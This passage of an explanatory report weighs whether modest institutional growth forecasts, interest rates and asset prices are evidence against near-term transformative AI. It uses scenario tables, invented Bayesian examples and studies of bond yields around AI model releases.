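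The table compares these with the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. The annual figures are compound averages over six years for Korinek and colleagues and seven years for Wachter and Wachter. They are in addition to ordinary growth of about 2%.

| Scenario | GDP gain from AI by 2030 | Average addition to growth | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 1.6% | 0.3 points a year | None given |
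| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 8.3% | 1.3 points a year | None given |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 32% | 4.7 points a year, with total growth reaching 15% | None given |
| Wachter and Wachter, moderate | 5.4% | 0.8 points a year | 25%, assumed |
| Wachter and Wachter, transformative | 19.7% | 2.6 points a year | 50%, assumed |
| Wachter and Wachter, singularity | 58.2% | 6.8 points a year | 25%, assumed |

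"Singularity" is a misleading name for this last case, because total growth would average about 9% a year. Explosive growth would multiply output more than sixfold in seven years.

The authors set the probabilities up to 2030 at 50% because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a boom happens. They did not base them on investment data or share prices. The average gain by 2030 is about 26% of GDP with those probabilities, but it would be under 9% if the chance of a boom were 10% in each year.

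Wachter and Wachter use stock valuations only for the years after 2030. Dividends on the S&P 500 index of large American companies are about 1% of share prices. If investors require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter treat the whole 7% as growth from AI booms, which implies a 4% chance of a boom each year. If 2 of the 7 percentage points reflected ordinary growth, the chance would be 3%. Their long-run growth rate, as AI comes to dominate the economy, is the same 7% or so a year that they inferred from share prices.

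The investment figures are better evidence of what managers believe than of what AI will do. The authors cite the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, when companies spent heavily on capacity that customers turned out not to need. Companies may also overinvest when each hopes to win most of the same market. If managers are wrong in either way, the first boom is smaller than 2.7 and every scenario built on it shrinks.

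Both papers show that an institution could give a growth rate for an extreme scenario without claiming to know how likely that scenario is. The highest rate in either paper is 15%, half of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, and neither paper includes the full loop in which automated research speeds up further research.

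## Are conservative forecasts evidence against near-term transformative AI?

Modest growth forecasts are weak evidence that transformative AI is far off, because most institutions would probably publish similar forecasts even if it were close. Their weight as evidence depends on how much more likely such forecasts are if transformative AI is far off than if it is close.

### How far the odds should move

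The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, then reads an institution's modest ten-year growth forecast. Suppose also that institutions publish modest forecasts 99% of the time when transformative AI is far off and 90% of the time when it is near.

In 1,000 hypothetical cases, transformative AI is near in 200 and far off in 800. The institution publishes a modest forecast in 180 of the 200 and 792 of the 800. A modest forecast therefore lowers the chance that transformative AI is near from 20% to only about 18.5% (180 of 972). If the institution published modest forecasts in only half of the cases where transformative AI is near, the chance would fall to about 11%.

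| Chance of a modest forecast if transformative AI is near | Chance that it is near, after a modest forecast | Chance that it is near, after a bold forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 71% |
| 50% | 11% | 93% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 96% |

The last column shows how the probability would change after a forecast of explosive growth. In the 90% row, such a forecast more than triples the probability, while a modest forecast barely changes it. Readers can therefore give little weight to another forecast of 2% growth and still take a forecast of 30% seriously if a central bank ever publishes one.

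Even if transformative AI is near, there is probably at least a 90% chance that an institution's baseline forecast will be modest. For the forecast to include explosive growth from AI, the institution's economists would have to recognise that transformative AI was coming, expect it to make growth explode, expect that to happen before the forecast ended, and publish the result. Even if each step has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, all four happen only about 6% of the time, so the forecast is modest about 94% of the time.

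When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume that AI would surpass people at most work by 2030, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s was still only 3.5%. This suggests that economists' modest growth forecasts are weak evidence about whether such AI is coming, since they forecast modest growth even when told that it is.

### What official forecasters know

The best reason to give these forecasts more weight is that the forecasters are good at their jobs. They study the economy full time, have a good record when they predict that the trend will continue, and see a lot of data on what businesses are doing. If AI were about to take over most work, they should notice firms reorganising around it.

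AI is still spreading. Fewer than one in five American firms use it, according to the World Bank. Wynne and Derr found that most surveys put adoption between 10% and 50%, depending on whom they ask and how they word the question, and that it is clearly rising. Users are disproportionately young, male and highly educated, they found. These figures give economists good grounds to expect modest growth over the next two or three years.

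The same figures are much weaker evidence of how capable AI will be in 2032. Official statistics cover the systems that firms already use, but not what AI companies are testing internally. The institutions' better data therefore helps them mainly in judging adoption.

Agreement among many institutions could still be strong evidence if they reached their conclusions independently. In the invented example, one modest forecast lowers the chance from 20% to 18.5%, and ten independent forecasts would lower it to about 9%. If all ten institutions had copied the same study, their forecasts would count as one, and the chance would stay at 18.5%. If they had relied on three independent studies, it would be about 16%.

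### One number, three documents

The same number can turn up in several places. For example, the Dallas Fed researchers' figure of 0.3 points a year began in March 2023 as Goldman's scenario for AI that could handle only very easy tasks.

In 2025 Wynne and Derr took the 0.3 points from the bottom of Goldman's range and called it "a more reasonable scenario" than the end of scarcity or human extinction. They did no new calculation of what AI could do. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, a column about economists and technologists, described the result as the researchers' "central forecast" and attributed the extreme scenarios to their central bank. But the figure rested on an assumption that AI would be weak, and nobody had forecast that it would stay weak.

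Wynne and Derr's choice of 0.3 points is somewhat informative, because they judged the bottom of Goldman's range more reasonable than its median of 1.5 or its top of 3.0. But this is two economists' judgement about Goldman's scenarios, and it shouldn't count as a separate estimate that agrees with Goldman's.

The World Bank also relies on a small number of studies. The estimates in its review range from Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year to about 1 point of TFP growth, converted from the same Goldman report. Its figures for the productivity gains from electricity and computers both come from Aghion and Bunel, whose own estimate for AI reuses Acemoglu's formula. For the share of tasks that AI will make more productive, it cites Acemoglu and Goldman again, along with an IMF study. Goldman, the Dallas Fed and the World Bank are therefore not three independent sources, because the Dallas Fed and the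 World Bank both draw on the Goldman report.

The sources these forecasts share, including Acemoglu and Goldman, mostly assume how capable AI will become instead of forecasting it, which makes the reliance on shared sources matter more. A low estimate made this way shows how limited AI would affect growth, but it isn't evidence that AI will remain limited.

### Three claims that people confuse

Arguments about these forecasts often run together three separate claims:

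1. Highly capable AI, able to do most of the work people do, is near.
2. Such AI would eventually produce explosive growth.
3. It would do so before the forecast ends.

A forecast of 2% growth until 2036 directly contradicts only the combined claim that highly capable AI will arrive in 2031 and cause explosive growth within five years. Someone can accept the forecast and still expect highly capable AI in 2031 if they think explosive growth will take longer than that or never happen.

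Even a perfect forecast might therefore be weak evidence about AI. In another invented example, someone gives highly capable AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2031. If it arrives, they give it a 40% chance of eventually causing explosive growth, and if it does, a 25% chance that this growth will begin by 2036. They then learn for certain that growth will stay modest until 2036.

| Belief | Before | After |
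|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI arrives by 2031 | 50% | 47% |
| It arrives by then and eventually produces explosive growth | 20% | 16% |
| It arrives by then and growth explodes by 2036 | 5% | 0% |

The effect is much larger for someone who expects growth to explode soon after such AI arrives. If they put the second figure at 80% and the third at 75%, learning for certain that growth will be modest would cut their 50% chance of highly capable AI to 29%. GDP forecasts therefore challenge people who expect an explosion within a few years of highly capable AI, but hardly affect the case of those who expect slow adoption or lasting bottlenecks. Real forecasts are far from certain, so they should move both groups less than these calculations suggest.

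Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires growth of 20–30% a year. A reliable forecast of 2% growth until 2036 would therefore rule out transformative AI in her sense, but leave open whether AI could already do most people's jobs.

The IMF's work shows that an institution can take the possibility of very capable AI in the near term seriously and still keep a modest baseline forecast. Barhoumi and colleagues report that some people in the technology industry now consider eight to ten years a conservative estimate for artificial general intelligence, a view known as the "San Francisco Consensus". Both scenarios at the IMF's workshop assumed very capable AI by the early 2030s and differed only in how fast it spread. The note also describes research by Kording and Marinescu on physical work, which suggests that even very rapid progress in AI would be unlikely to cause explosive growth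 without a major change in the structure of the economy.

Economists and AI specialists have also disagreed about the first claim. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070, though the answers depended on how the question was worded. The more recent survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that the economic effects of such AI are the bigger source of disagreement. Readers cannot tell from a growth forecast which claim its author rejects.

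### What lenders seem to expect

Interest rates offer a different kind of evidence, because people who lend for 30 years lose money if they misjudge the future. Chow and co-authors argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates, whether it turns out well or badly. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect everyone to die have no reason to save at all. With fewer savings available, borrowers have to pay more. The textbook formula for the neutral rate therefore needs an extra term:

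real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + θ × growth of income per head

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post in January 2023. Because 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly underestimating it. Their conclusion doesn't favour either possibility, but the first will appeal to anyone who thinks markets are usually good at combining what investors know.

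The theory depends on real interest rates rising with expected growth, a link economists have often struggled to find in the data. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so they didn't have to guess how much inflation investors expected. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They call this suggestive, since the periods overlap and correlation alone doesn't show a cause. They found a similar link in surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries.

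Interest rates have several advantages over GDP forecasts as evidence about transformative AI. They extend 30 years or more, while most institutions' estimates of AI's effect cover about ten. No convention requires lenders to ignore unlikely outcomes, and bond prices reflect the chance of extinction, which growth forecasts leave out. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses interest rates to judge whether investors expect such AI.

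However, low interest rates can rule out only a strong belief in explosive growth. The table shows the 30-year real interest rate that the formula implies if θ is 1, people are not impatient, and income grows by 2% a year for the first 20 years. In the final ten years, there is some chance that income grows by 30% a year instead of 2%.

| Chance of 30% growth in the last ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
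|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| Certain | 10.6% |

A 20% chance of explosive growth adds only 0.7 percentage points to interest rates, because lenders set rates mostly for the ordinary future, in which the repayment will matter to them. A 20% chance of extinction before the loan falls due has nearly the same effect. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't consider explosive growth likely, but they are consistent with a probability high enough that governments should take it seriously.

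A difference of 0.7 points is also hard to detect. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, note that many estimates of the US neutral real rate have risen by about 1 point since 2020. Some economists attribute part of the rise to AI. Christensen and Rudebusch tested this by adding up the changes in their estimates during the three days around each major AI release. The estimated rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those windows. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and news about monetary policy explained none of it. They call the rise a puzzle but warn that their sample is short and their estimates are imprecise.

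### The same fall in yields, read two ways

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi also found that interest rates fall when AI companies release new models. They studied 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mostly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

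In the simplest model, this would mean that investors responded to better AI by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, whether good or bad. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" after an earlier version of the study appeared. But Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the price of bonds with no direct connection to it.

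If growth expectations explain all of the fall in interest rates, the simplest model implies that the 30 releases together lowered expected consumption growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is surprisingly large. Andrews and Farboodi therefore discuss other explanations, though their data can't settle which one is right. AI may enrich shareholders while making the people who buy safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. The rich may also save much of what they gain, which would push interest rates down. Faster growth could also make US government debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default didn't clearly change around the releases.

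The first of these explanations can reverse the prediction of Chow and colleagues. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. If that model is right, low rates are compatible with investors expecting a boom far beyond any official upper scenario. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings a stream of new products, for example, extra money may stay valuable to people who are already much richer, so they would have less reason to stop saving.

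Investors may also have little reason to work out the right probability. A correct bet on a company earns a profit the investor can spend, but a bet on explosive growth or extinction pays off when the investor is either very rich anyway or dead. Investors could profit earlier if others changed their minds and bond prices fell, though nobody knows how long that would take. According to a reply posted with Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, no analyst gets paid to find out whether the probability of extinction is 1% or 10%. If few investors have studied the question, bond prices reflect the same inattention as a forecast that leaves AI out.

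Corporate investment and stock valuations suggest bigger effects from AI. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and, according to Wachter and Wachter, risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. The World Bank says valuations of AI-linked firms are at record highs. The 2023 essay on AGI by 2043 listed high prices for AGI-related assets, along with high interest rates, as signs to expect if AGI were coming. But companies can justify their spending with much less than explosive growth, so this is evidence of large expected profits and only indirectly of transformative AI.

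### Whom to defer to

Economists and AI researchers have argued with each other about how much the historical record should count. Thornhill writes that many technologists think economists are trying to predict the future by looking at the past. Thornhill also describes a seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab led by Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the review of objections to explosive growth. Besiroglu is also a founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. He argued that AI "effectively turns labour into a type of capital", because companies could add digital workers in huge numbers.

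The case for deferring to economists rests partly on history. Proponents of electricity and computers could each explain why their technology would break the trend of 2% growth in American incomes, but the trend held. Economists have studied how the gains from such technologies turned out smaller in the national accounts than in the laboratory, while newcomers with persuasive arguments about AI usually haven't. Superforecasters, who have no stake in the growth models, also expect moderate growth. Someone who disagrees with both groups should first suspect a mistake in their own reasoning.

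The reply is that experts deserve deference only on questions they have studied. Economists know a great deal about economies in which workers are scarce, but all their data comes from such economies. If AI can do the work and companies can build more of it, the long record of 2% growth contains no comparable case. Most institutional estimates also take AI's abilities as given, so they don't forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

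This reply is convincing about AI's arrival but much less convincing about what happens afterwards. Erik Brynjolfsson, the director of the Stanford lab, told Thornhill that there is a lot of truth in both sides' positions. In his studies of steam, electricity and computers, the biggest economic effects often came from complementary investments, such as new ways of organising work, rather than from spending on the technology itself. Economists are the right people to ask how long those investments take. Even on that question, some readers defer to the institutions more than the institutions themselves ask. The World Bank wants projections of AI-driven growth treated "with caution", and Barhoumi and colleagues write that policymakers can't assume any single baseline for AI.

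Deferring to AI specialists about the arrival date also has problems. People who expect AI to change everything are more likely to work on it, and some, like Besiroglu, run companies that depend on it. Their forecasts also cover a wide range of dates and change quickly. According to Chow and colleagues, Cotra estimated in 2020 that transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving after 2100. Her median date was 2050, and two years later she had moved it to 2040.
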